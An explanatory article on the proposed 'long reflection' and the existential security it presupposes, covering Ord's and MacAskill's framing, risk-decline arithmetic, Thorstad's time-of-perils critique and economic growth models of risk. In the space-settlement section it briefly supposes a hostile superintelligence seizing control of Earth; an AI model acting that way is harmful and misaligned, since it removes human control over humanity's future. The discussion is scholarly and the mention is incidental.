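# The long reflection and the existential security it would first require

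## The proposal and its three stages

The long reflection is a proposed future period, lasting centuries or much longer, during which people would deliberate about what is of value before taking any step that their descendants could not undo. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two philosophers at Oxford, developed the proposal in the late 2010s. Both helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good, and much of the debate about the idea has taken place on that movement's podcasts and forums. They propose that humanity should first make itself safe from the catastrophes that could destroy its future, then think for a long time, and only afterwards commit itself to something permanent, such as settling other star systems.

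### The three phases

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord set out a strategy in three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. He argues that technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself, while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", and he thinks the next few centuries will decide whether humanity closes that gap or loses its future. He credited this framing to the astronomer Carl Sagan in a Future of Life Institute podcast about the book, also titled *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity has survived natural risks for some 2,000 centuries, so Ord puts those risks below 1 in 1,000 per century, but he believes the risks humanity now poses to itself are substantially higher. A typical species lasts about a million years and *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough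 to get into serious trouble and too impatient to think about the rest of their life.

The first phase is meant to end that danger. Ord defines existential security as a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, so that the total risk over all future time remains small. *The Precipice* divides the work into two strands, in a passage quoted at length in *What is existential security*, an explanatory post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first strand is to get humanity out of immediate danger by working directly on the most pressing risks and changing norms and institutions in the near term. The second is to build lasting safeguards, so that later generations notice new risks early and either manage or avoid them. Ord compares the first strand to fighting the latest fire and the second to making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat. MacAskill has spoken of bringing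 the risk down to "basically zero". Ord says zero is impossible and warns that trying to reach it could backfire.

In the second phase, people would try to work out what a good future would be while postponing choices that could not be reversed. In a 2026 reply to Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post proposing an alternative to the long reflection, Ord wrote that he and MacAskill had in mind a pause on radical steps, such as building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain) or scattering humanity across the galaxy. They had never proposed banning all new technology until the thinking was done, he wrote. On the podcast he also gave the example of whether human beings should redesign themselves by genetic engineering or give way to digital successors. He called that a critically important choice and hoped that humanity would make it deliberately, rather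 than simply "letting people do whatever they want".

MacAskill tends to describe the second phase as a research project on the meaning of life. Ord sees it more loosely, as a continuation of the untidy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over thousands of years, alongside scientific work to establish what is physically achievable and what each route would require us to give up.

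In the third phase, humanity carries out whatever the second recommends, so neither Ord nor MacAskill supplies a blueprint. To indicate the possible scale, Ord notes that if travellers could cross about seven light years in one journey and establish a self-sustaining settlement on arrival, their descendants could eventually settle the whole galaxy, where some of today's stars will still be burning in 10 trillion years. MacAskill has suggested that the outcome might be a compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and flourishing as common sense understands them and other large parts devoted to pure bliss.

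### Four terms

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Because the loss must be permanent, even an immense disaster may not qualify. The Black Death, for example, killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, but civilisation there did not collapse and its long-term potential was not destroyed.

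Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a course of history can no longer be changed in practice. A world government would cause lock-in if it imposed one moral doctrine and enforced it by means that no later generation could dismantle. Space settlement could have the same effect, since distance may make it impossible for anyone to correct settlers or their values. MacAskill named spreading to the stars as a drastic lock-in action that should wait for ethical reflection, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *William MacAskill*.

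Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, rather than about the facts. Someone may know every fact about a case in which killing one person would save five and still not know whether the killing would be wrong. MacAskill wrote his doctoral thesis on how to act under moral uncertainty, and he explains his answer by analogy with ordinary risk. A person who believes that a glass of beer is 99% likely to be delicious and 1% likely to be poisoned will leave it alone, because the small chance of death outweighs the likely pleasure. The general rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the action with the highest total. MacAskill argues that we should treat moral views similarly, weighting how good or bad an action is on each view by the probability that the view is correct. He complains that many moral philosophers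 behave like football fans, picking a favourite theory and acting as if it were certain.

The rule has at least two problems. A theory that counts consequences and one that forbids killing may share no scale for comparing what is at stake under each. And if a theory holds that lying is infinitely wrong, even a one-in-a-million credence in it is enough for the rule to forbid a lie that would save a hundred lives. So humanity cannot simply compute the best compromise between its present moral views and act on it. MacAskill counts how to act on a range of such views among the hard questions to leave to people who have more time.

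Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A town that cuts down an old wood cannot get it back, so leaving it standing for another year preserves the choice. The same reasoning applies to choosing a future under moral uncertainty. If people may come to understand value better, they can gain something by not committing to a future before then.

### How the idea developed

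Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to establish the study of existential risk, had stated the core of this reasoning by 2013. He remarked that our present understanding of value may well be confused, so there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise value and to steer the future accordingly. MacAskill added a stage of history in which to use that ability.

He did so in two interviews in 2018. *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), published in January, was the first. In it, MacAskill began with the moral errors of past thinkers. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery on the ground that some people could not have good lives without it. If the best minds of earlier ages were confident in such views, MacAskill argued, our own age probably holds some that are as bad. He concluded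 that we should do more moral research and keep our options open.

MacAskill then came to the long reflection through a problem of coordination. People disagree about the best future, so no single picture of it can serve as a common purpose for civilisation, but people with very different values might all agree to aim for a state in which humanity is safe and can work out which future is best. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. He thought they should begin with as little locked in as possible, including any particular method of doing ethics, and should promote only what looks good on almost any view: more intelligence, better knowledge of the world, greater empathy, more time and more cooperation. Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview, teased him that this meant handing whole planets to academic philosophers. MacAskill granted that the conclusion might look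 self-serving coming from a moral philosopher, but held that anyone who rejects it must deny either that moral uncertainty deserves to be taken very seriously or that moral philosophy can make at least some progress.

The second interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (September 2018), made the order of the stages explicit. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked how to build AI systems that act well when nobody is sure what acting well is. MacAskill separated three problems: getting an AI to do what its user wants, getting it to serve the varied wishes of a whole society, and finding out what is actually right. For the third, he advised humanity to "punt it". He said humanity should first reduce extinction risk and reach a position of existential security, then build a society that can reflect for as long as necessary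 with its options open. Problems such as poverty might be solved along the way. *What is existential security* reports that a web search in February 2020 found only one relevant earlier use of the term, MacAskill's from 2018, so the name of the first phase seems to come from this interview.

The idea entered an academic programme in February 2019, when Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, listed the questions that a new Oxford institute hoped to study. They wrote that the long reflection "may be argued" to be warranted before an irreversible decision of immense importance, and asked whether humanity is, or is likely to be, in such a situation and, if so, how it should carry out the reflection. Elsewhere they asked a question that bears directly on the plan, which is how likely it is that the people who eventually decide will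 be people to whom we would now be happy to defer, since option value is a reason to prevent extinction only if they are.

A year later, for *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MichaelA searched the web and two discussion forums and found very few public sources beyond the two interviews and a paragraph in the agenda. He posted the collection on 5 March 2020, the day Ord's *The Precipice* came out. Unlike the interviews, Ord's book gave a developed account of the security that has to come first and placed the reflection in a strategy for humanity as a whole. MacAskill returned to the subject in *What We Owe the Future*, which came out on 16 August 2022, according to Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022).

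### How long it would last

The proposed lengths differ by a factor of thousands. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* gives "centuries (or more)" for Ord in 2020, perhaps tens of thousands of years for the research agenda, thousands or millions of years for Dai in a 2019 post, and perhaps a million years for MacAskill in his second interview. Eight months before that interview, MacAskill had talked of 10,000 years and of tens of thousands. In 2026 Ord was more specific, writing that the ideal would be thousands of years, with millions as an upper bound.

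Most of these figures, including MacAskill's, come from comparing the delay with the future beyond it, rather than from estimating how long moral inquiry takes. The Earth may stay habitable for another half a billion to a billion years, and MacAskill estimates that the stars will burn out in a hundred trillion years. He likened the reflection to the time a young person spends examining their values before choosing a career. If the future lasts one billion years, 10,000 years is one part in 100,000, equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life, and a million years is equivalent to about a month. Ord's upper bound rests on a similar comparison, marking the point at which waiting would begin to lose us an appreciable fraction of the future.

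Ord bases his preference for thousands of years on the historical record. He argues that moral thought has advanced a great deal over the past three thousand years, though often only a tiny and scattered number of people had the ability and freedom to take part. If the traps in which the process could get stuck are removed and it is given long enough, he thinks "we should get there". But this is a single run of history seen in hindsight, so it is at best a rough guide to pace. MacAskill's comparison is no guide to pace, because it shows only that humanity might have time for a long inquiry, not whether 10,000 years of it would accomplish more than 200.

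### Before or after superintelligence

*The Precipice* is not explicit about whether the reflection should come before or after humanity builds superintelligence. Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy, had understood it as coming before, and he asked Ord about this in the discussion below *The Long (Self-)Correction*. Ord answered that he had pictured it before, and that he thought MacAskill had too. He said that the risk of creating superintelligence "doesn't have to be borne", and that a well-managed world would instead develop many narrower and safer tools, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematical software Mathematica. It would delay the dangerous technology until people could be sure that the risk was low, had designed a low-risk version, or had concluded that the risk was unavoidable.

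MacAskill's remarks in 2018 suggest the opposite. In January he said the reflection would start with far greater technological power and "basically vast intelligence compared to what we have now". That could refer to enhanced humans, since he also mentioned post-humanity and people with higher IQs, and the research agenda mentions improved cognitive ability. His remarks in September are harder to read this way. He supposed then that AI systems already run the economy, and proposed that they also do moral philosophy, supplying arguments and perhaps creating new kinds of moral experience, while humans kept the final judgement or handed it over only gradually. He said that telling such systems to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", because it would close off the options that the reflection is meant to protect. When Perry summed up the sequence as technical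 work on controlling AI, up to what might be superintelligence, followed by the long reflection, MacAskill agreed, joking that "then comes the million years of philosophy".

Ord is the authority on what Ord had in mind. His guess about MacAskill fits the transcripts poorly, although an AI that can run an economy need not surpass the best humans in every domain, and MacAskill did not use the word superintelligence when he described the stage. (Viatopia, MacAskill's later and more general idea of a society on track for a near-best future, is explicitly a condition for the time after superintelligence, according to participants in the same discussion.)

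The difficulty comes at a different point in each reading. If the reflection comes first, the pause must keep everyone who would profit from superintelligence from building it, perhaps for thousands of years. In 2020 Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he did not recommend trying to slow technological progress, because a country that held off would see others pull ahead, and because the few people who cared about the long-term future would only alienate those they needed to persuade. That advice is consistent with his later answer, since it concerned a divided world and the long reflection presupposes a world far better coordinated than that one. If superintelligence comes first, building it safely is part of the security phase, and people must decide what it will do and whom it will obey before the long deliberation about values begins.

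### What the plan depends on

On either reading, the plan works only if security can come first. The main objection in the EA Forum entry is that it cannot, because removing nearly all existential risk would probably require large and irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds. The reflection was supposed to inform those decisions. Dai doubts the order for another reason, expecting security only once humanity has largely corrected its own flaws. Ord still thinks his sequence is roughly right, but accepts that a strict division into first removing every trap and then reflecting "is a simplification".

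The pause must also last longer than any human institution has so far. When Perry asked MacAskill how likely all this was, he declined to give a number but called it "very unlikely". By default, he expected that many nations and billions of people would not manage anything so carefully coordinated. He cited the eradication of smallpox as evidence that large-scale cooperation does sometimes happen, and he thought that support from the political leaders of the United States, China and Russia would by itself be very promising. However, the smallpox campaign had an end in sight, and nobody stood to gain by keeping the disease.

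The deliberation also has to yield an answer, or enough of one to act on. MacAskill hopes that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and says that if they didn't, he would become more doubtful that one exists. In 2018 he gave about even odds to the view that nothing is good or bad. He sets that possibility aside because, if nothing matters, a wasted search does no harm. He expects the process to end with confidence spread over several moral views rather than certainty in one, and the people alive then would still have to decide how to divide the future among those views.

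## Existential security: how low the risk must go and stay

Even a small risk adds up if it never falls. Suppose humanity cut the risk of existential catastrophe to 1% per century and held it there. Catastrophe would then come after 100 centuries on average, which Ord notes in *The Precipice* is only 5% of the time humanity has survived so far. The chance of surviving all 100 centuries would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000.

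### A falling risk

Ord contrasts this with a risk that keeps shrinking. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of surviving every century is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%

In this calculation, humanity has a better than nine in ten chance of never suffering a catastrophe, even over infinitely many centuries. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in each later century is so close to 1 that multiplying by all of them lowers the overall chance only slightly.

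More generally, let h be the risk in the first century and q the share of the risk that remains from one century to the next (0.9 in Ord's example). Century n, counting from zero, then carries a risk of h·qⁿ, and the chance of surviving for ever is the product of (1 − h·qⁿ) over all n. When h is small, each factor is close to exp(−h·qⁿ). The exponents form a geometric series that sums to −h/(1 − q), so the chance of surviving for ever is roughly exp(−h/(1 − q)). In Ord's example, that is exp(−0.1), or 90.48%.

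In 2020 Ord put the existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, rather than 1%. With the same decline of a tenth per century, the exact product gives humanity only about a 17% chance of surviving indefinitely. The approximation gives 19%, which is slightly too high because it is accurate only for small risks. The table shows how the result varies with the starting risk and the rate of decline.

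| Risk in the first century | Fall from each century to the next | Chance of never suffering a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 0% |
| 1% | a hundredth | 37% |
| 1% | a tenth | 90% |
| 1 in 6 | a tenth | 17% |
| 1 in 12 | a tenth | 43% |
| 1 in 6 | a fifth | 42% |
| 1 in 6 | a half | 70% |

If existential risk this century is 1 in 6, humanity's chance of long-term survival is at most about 83%, however low the risk falls in later centuries.

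A risk can also fall forever and still be too high. If the risk were 1% in the first century, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on, it would shrink towards zero, but the sum of the risks would grow without limit and catastrophe would be certain in the end. Long-run survival is possible only if the sum is finite.

In his EA Forum post *What is existential security*, Michael Aird pointed out one exception to the rule that risk must keep falling: a constant risk can suffice if it is tiny and the future is finite. He imagined a future that ends after a trillion years, perhaps with the death of the last stars. At an annual risk of 1 in 100 trillion, the total risk over that time is about 1%. But the tolerable level depends on how long the future lasts. Over the hundred trillion years that MacAskill gives for the stars to last, the same annual risk would reduce the chance of survival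 to 37%.

### Preserving, protecting and the risk budget

Getting through the present dangers, which Ord calls *preserving* humanity's potential, lowers the first few terms of the sum. Building lasting safeguards, which he calls *protecting* it, lowers all the rest. If the risk starts at 1 in 6 and falls by a tenth each century, halving it in this century alone raises the chance of long-run survival from 17% to 19%, while doubling the rate of decline raises it to 42%. This comparison seems to favour protecting, but it leaves out how hard each change would be, and nobody can build safeguards after a catastrophe. Ord recommends working on both in parallel.

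Ord also proposes that humanity set "a strict risk budget over our entire future" and divide it among the generations. If people accept a 10% chance of catastrophe over all time, a single century at 1% uses about a tenth of the budget, and one at 1 in 6 exceeds it. Ord calls the budget non-renewable. A generation that has survived a dangerous century may see it differently, because that danger is past and its own prospects look as good as its grandparents' once did. If every generation reasons this way and allows itself a fresh 10%, the total risk climbs towards 100%. The budget therefore works only if later generations keep to the share that earlier ones set for them.

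Any limit on total existential risk must also cover natural risks. Ord puts these at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which is negligible beside his estimate of 1 in 6 for all existential risks this century. But if natural risk stayed at that level, humanity would survive it for only about a million years on average. A civilisation hoping to last as long as the Earth stays habitable would eventually have to deal with asteroids and supervolcanoes as well as its own weapons.

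### What might make the risk fall

Ord thinks steady effort could make the risk fall over time, because some work reduces the danger in many centuries at once. His examples are a better understanding of existential risk, a more prudent and patient civilisation, and institutions that investigate and manage new threats. This assumes that knowledge and institutions survive, or that each generation rebuilds them, and that they remain useful against dangers their founders never imagined. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that an institution founded now might last several centuries, but finds it hard to believe that it or its descendants would still be operating in millions of years.

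Thorstad also questions how much greater wisdom could reduce the risk. Ord describes humanity as a collective agent that could mature by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad argues that a nation with 5% of the world's people already has reason to care about 5% of those at risk, so a single actor uniting all nations would give existential risk at most twenty times as much weight as that nation does. He considers this far too little to produce the drop in risk that Ord needs. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations have made some governments slightly more patient, but he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. The strongest proposed institutions, such as worldwide surveillance or a world government, might achieve more but would bring dangers of their own.

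The risk might also fall because, as Ord suggests, humanity may reach a point after which it introduces no new dangerous technologies. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish two kinds of risk in *Existential Risk and Growth*. State risk comes from living with a technology. For example, as long as many people can engineer a deadly pathogen, someone may release one. Transition risk comes from developing a technology, as when an experiment has consequences that nobody foresaw. If humanity survived every discovery up to that point, transition risk would end. State risk would remain, so people would still need a defence against each dangerous thing they had learned to make.

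*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. Superintelligence may be impossible, but if it arrives, humanity either survives or does not, so on this view people face the risk once rather than every century. A benign superintelligence that controlled events might also neutralise the other risks, though the critique accepts Thorstad's point that this protection would have to be permanent. Thorstad leaves AI out of his paper because he considers the questions it raises too difficult to settle there. This is a large gap, since Ord attributes more of the present risk to AI than to any other source.

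The third hope is settlement beyond Earth. If two settlements each faced an independent risk of 1% per century, the probability that both would perish in the same century would be 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. Thorstad agrees that an asteroid or supervolcano is unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession, but on Ord's figures, removing every natural risk would leave this century's total risk at almost exactly 1 in 6. A hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth would hardly be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements around different stars would be better protected, since a catastrophe that cannot travel faster than light might take years to reach them, but settling other stars is many millennia away. Thorstad notes that other writers expect settlement to increase the risk by adding new causes of war. The plan also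 postpones settling other stars until after the reflection, so it cannot rely on those settlements for safety beforehand.

### Whether the danger is temporary

All these hopes are versions of what Thorstad, borrowing a phrase from Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that existential risk is high now and will stay high for some centuries, but will drop to a low level if humanity survives. Thorstad came to the hypothesis by asking how valuable it is to reduce existential risk. He argues that a high risk usually makes reducing it less valuable, whereas most people who think the risk is high take that as a reason to prioritize reducing it.

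His working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In this model, every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of catastrophe, after which there is nothing of value. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries of human life if the risk is 20%, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

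Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f·r, and the value that depends on its survival, counting this century and everything after it, is v/r. Multiplying the two gives f·v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the effort is more likely to save humanity, but humanity's expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel.

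Thorstad then makes the assumptions more generous. If a century's value grows in proportion to its distance from now, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a present century when the risk is 20% and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. So the higher the risk, the less the same percentage cut is worth. Even an action that cut the risk by 90% in every century would be worth only 45 centuries if the risk had been 20%.

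The result changes if the danger ends. Thorstad supposes that a risk r lasts for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level. Nearly all the value of reducing this century's risk then comes from f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·V, where f is the fraction of this century's risk that is removed and V is the value of the safe future. With r at 20% and a danger that lasts two centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries if the later risk is 0.1%, and 160 if it is 0.01%. But if the danger lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century at either level, because humanity almost certainly dies before it reaches safety. Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of death each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should do everything possible to survive, but if it lasts a year, they might do better to enjoy the time left.

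This mathematics does not count against seeking existential security. It gives modest values to actions that reduce the risk for one century, or by a fixed share in every century, whereas Ord's protecting strand is meant to shorten the dangerous period and make the later risk very small. In Thorstad's model, the value of cutting the risk in every century grows without limit as the cut approaches 100%. He replies that he knows of no proposal that could eliminate the risk for all time, but Ord asks for less than that. A risk that kept falling would also make the safe future worth more than it is in Thorstad's model, where the later risk is low but constant.

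Thorstad's stronger argument is that the pessimists' own reasoning suggests the risk will rise. They think it is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still, so anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why. In the 2022 working paper he called the hypothesis probably false, but in the published article he says only that it is not well supported. The alternatives also need support, since claiming that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever is as bold as claiming that it will drop. Even a small chance of a short time of perils may be enough to act on. Someone who gives only a 10% probability to the case in which the effort is worth 160 centuries should still value it at 16 centuries or more, though an argument of this form can make almost any hopeful story about the future look important.

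### Growth as a route to safety

Economists have supplied the most developed reason to think the danger will pass. Many believe that pollution follows an environmental Kuznets curve, rising as a country grows rich and then falling once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about further consumption. In a draft first circulated in 2019, Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk might follow the same curve. In his model, one part of the economy produces consumption, which raises risk, and another produces safety, which lowers it. Under certain conditions, dividing labour optimally between the two drives risk towards zero. He added that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew fast enough with the size of the economy and research quickly ran into diminishing returns.

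Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils but has several objections. Most pessimists think that risk comes from technology such as advanced biology and AI and has little to do with consumption. Safety research can itself be dangerous, because a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Ord is among those who advise against developing such devices. The result also holds only if societies spend the optimal amount on safety, but each nation would rather leave that to others, and much of the benefit goes to people who do not yet exist.

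Aschenbrenner rewrote the model with Trammell, and they say they believe the 2024 version withstands Thorstad's criticism. This version starts with the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. Adding up the hazard rate over the whole future gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance of long-run survival is exp(−X). This is the continuous form of Ord's calculation, and survival is again possible only if X is finite.

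The level of technology, A, sets the most that society could consume. Society consumes a share x of that and gives up the rest for safety, either by forgoing dangerous kinds of production or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is a constant times A^α·x^β, so it rises as technology improves and falls as society consumes a smaller share. A planner, who may care little about the distant future, chooses x at each moment to best balance consumption and safety.

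At first the planner sets x at 1, because people are poor and an extra unit of consumption matters a great deal. During this period the hazard rate rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. Past a certain point the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption, and the hazard rate starts to fall.

Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of lasting forever. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and catastrophe is still certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prefer values above 1, partly because several empirical studies support them.

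They illustrate the model with γ at 1.5, technology growing at 2% a year and a hazard rate today of about 0.1% a year. The risk peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to read, so the 65% is not a forecast. With the same values, the hazard rate eventually falls by about a third per century, more than three times as fast as in Ord's example. But it falls only with the fifth root of technology, so cutting the risk tenfold takes a hundred-thousandfold rise in what the economy could produce.

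Growth cannot continue at that pace throughout a long reflection. Thorstad calculates that at 2.1% a year, income per head would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Once growth slows, something else has to keep the risk down, so the economic model may explain how humanity gets through the next few centuries but not how it stays safe for ten thousand years.

The revised model meets Thorstad's first objection only in part. Risk now rises with technology, as he wanted, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is greater than α. In practice this means that people can always reduce the risk by holding consumption where it is and spending all further growth on safety. If α were the larger, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to nothing. Someone who fears that a single cheap pathogen could defeat any defence is in effect denying this assumption, and no data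 settle the matter. (In slides for a January 2025 conference talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner agreed with Thorstad that earlier writers had defended the time of perils "surprisingly little, for its importance".)

His objection about optimal policy stands, and they concede that poor policy could weaken or reverse their conclusions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve from appearing, and models extinction risk as rising with consumption, in one case towards a fixed upper limit, with no safety spending to offset it. A likely cause of such failure, raised in a comment in a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that states build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that fear does not fade as they grow rich. If this is right, Thorstad's twentyfold limit on what unity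 could achieve looks too low, since ending the rivalry would remove a reason for creating the danger as well as making nations care more about one another's safety.

The model also implies that halting technological progress does not bring safety if the hazard rate is above zero at that point, because the rate stays there and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". If all the danger came from developing new technology (transition risk), stopping would be the safest course. They grant, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth raises transition risk if many experiments at once are more dangerous than the same experiments in sequence. But they add that the safest growth rate remains above zero as long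 as there is any state risk.

Ord's pause is selective, so the model's case against stagnation does not apply to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result concerns progress across the board, and that promoting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all progress. The model does rule out achieving security by freezing the present arrangement and waiting.

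### How anyone would know

Even if the risk fell to a safe level, people could not confirm this from experience for a very long time. If humanity survives n centuries, any constant risk above about 3/n per century would have given it less than a 5% chance of surviving that long. Humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries therefore suggests a natural risk below about 1 in 700 per century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a lower estimate, based partly on the survival of other mammals, that natural risk is below 1 in 870,000 per year.

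No such record exists for the dangers that humanity creates. The nuclear age began in 1945, and 81 years without catastrophe are weak evidence of safety, because even a risk of 50% per century would leave a better-than-even chance of avoiding catastrophe for that long. Only survivors can examine the record, so they will always find that humanity has survived, however unlikely that was. The 3/n rule also assumes that the risk stays the same, but new technology keeps changing it.

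People must therefore estimate the risk by argument, and their estimates vary widely. A reviewer of Ord's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that there is little hard evidence about unprecedented events, and that treating such cases more sceptically could give a risk of 1 in 1,000 for this century instead of Ord's 1 in 6. If the risk falls by a tenth each century, the chance of long-run survival is 17% starting from Ord's figure and 99% starting from the sceptical one. On the sceptical estimate, humanity may already have existential security, so people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether the first stage of the plan is over.

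Better arguments would narrow the range, but they cannot easily establish that the risk is tiny. Suppose experts calculate a risk of one in a billion per century, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their reasoning is mistaken and the true risk is 1%. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000 per century, ten thousand times the figure they calculated. Aird's constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year is far lower than such a calculation could support.

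Ord's test is more practical because it requires only that humanity be firmly on course to handle new risks, without having to foresee them all. People can observe within a lifetime whether institutions notice new threats early and how well they contain smaller accidents and epidemics. This evidence would still be indirect, since an institution that copes with a hundred small outbreaks may fail against a pathogen designed to defeat it.

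The first stage would end with a judgement that might be wrong. At a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, a long reflection of 10,000 years would have about a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Humanity would have to survive for about 300,000 years at that level of risk before experience alone could confirm that it was so low.

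## What waiting costs and what it could gain

MacAskill sees a reason to spend thousands of years thinking before acting, even once humanity is safe. The moral errors of past thinkers such as Aristotle suggest that our own age is making some as grave. Some of the choices ahead will be irreversible, so a mistake in one of them could last as long as civilisation does. It is therefore worth learning more before choosing, but only if humanity would lose less from the delay than from the mistakes it would prevent. That depends on how much better a future chosen after reflection would be than one chosen without it, and on what humanity would lose or risk in the meantime.

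### Past errors and present ones

In *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog asks what earlier societies would have taken with them into space. A few hundred years ago it might have been slavery, and sixty years ago racial segregation. Today it might be factory farming.

One could reply that this history also shows progress. People abolished slavery, and a generation that inherits such corrections should have fewer errors left than Aristotle's had. That weakens the case against our own views but doesn't defeat it, because we can't count the errors that remain.

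Moral disagreement today is also evidence of present error. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes how the present world looks from several widely held moral outlooks. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million killings a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. Most religious believers think most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. Cosmopolitans think rich countries let millions of children die of easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think the suffering of farmed animals, tens of billions each year, may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries. These outlooks contradict one another, so a great many people alive now must be badly wrong about something important, whichever side is right.

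In *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) says the argument about being wrong works even if moral questions have no correct answers. Someone who rejects objective moral truth can replace "the correct view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection, and still worry that the future will not match them.

A mistake about space could be especially hard to undo. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first wave of space settlement to capture nearly all the resources humanity will ever have, partly because a star system may be easier to defend than to conquer. No choice about how to use those resources is safe on every reasonable view. If settlers may keep whatever they reach first, a few people could end up owning almost everything. If everyone alive receives an equal share, some will waste theirs or use it to do harm. Leaving most of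 the universe untouched would please some environmentalists and some people whose main concern is suffering, but others would see it as throwing away nearly everything of value.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that reflection improves decisions. If thinking more before big decisions would not help, then thinking less probably would, because it would be a coincidence if people already thought exactly the right amount. This argument supports some extra thought but not ten thousand years of it, since further thought might stop helping after fifty years.

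### How narrow the target may be

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that many prosperous and peaceful futures would probably fall well short of ideal. If almost all of them came close, humanity would gain little by reflecting first. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a mostly-great future as one with at least half that value. On their scale, one future is more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the first and extinction is better than getting the second for certain.

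Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. They argue that even this world could miss most of what was possible, and that its inhabitants might never notice. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows with the number of flourishing lives, a civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what it could have. People might own digital minds as they now own software, and those minds might have much worse lives than they could have had. People might also fill the universe with machines that feel bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a mistake if those are part of what makes a life good. If only experience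 matters, the mistake would be to spend the same resources on friendship and knowledge.

The value of a future may be more like a product than a sum, so one serious flaw could remove most of it. In a toy model by Moorhouse and MacAskill, a future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of five independent factors, and its value is the product of those scores. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average value of a future is only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures reach half that value.

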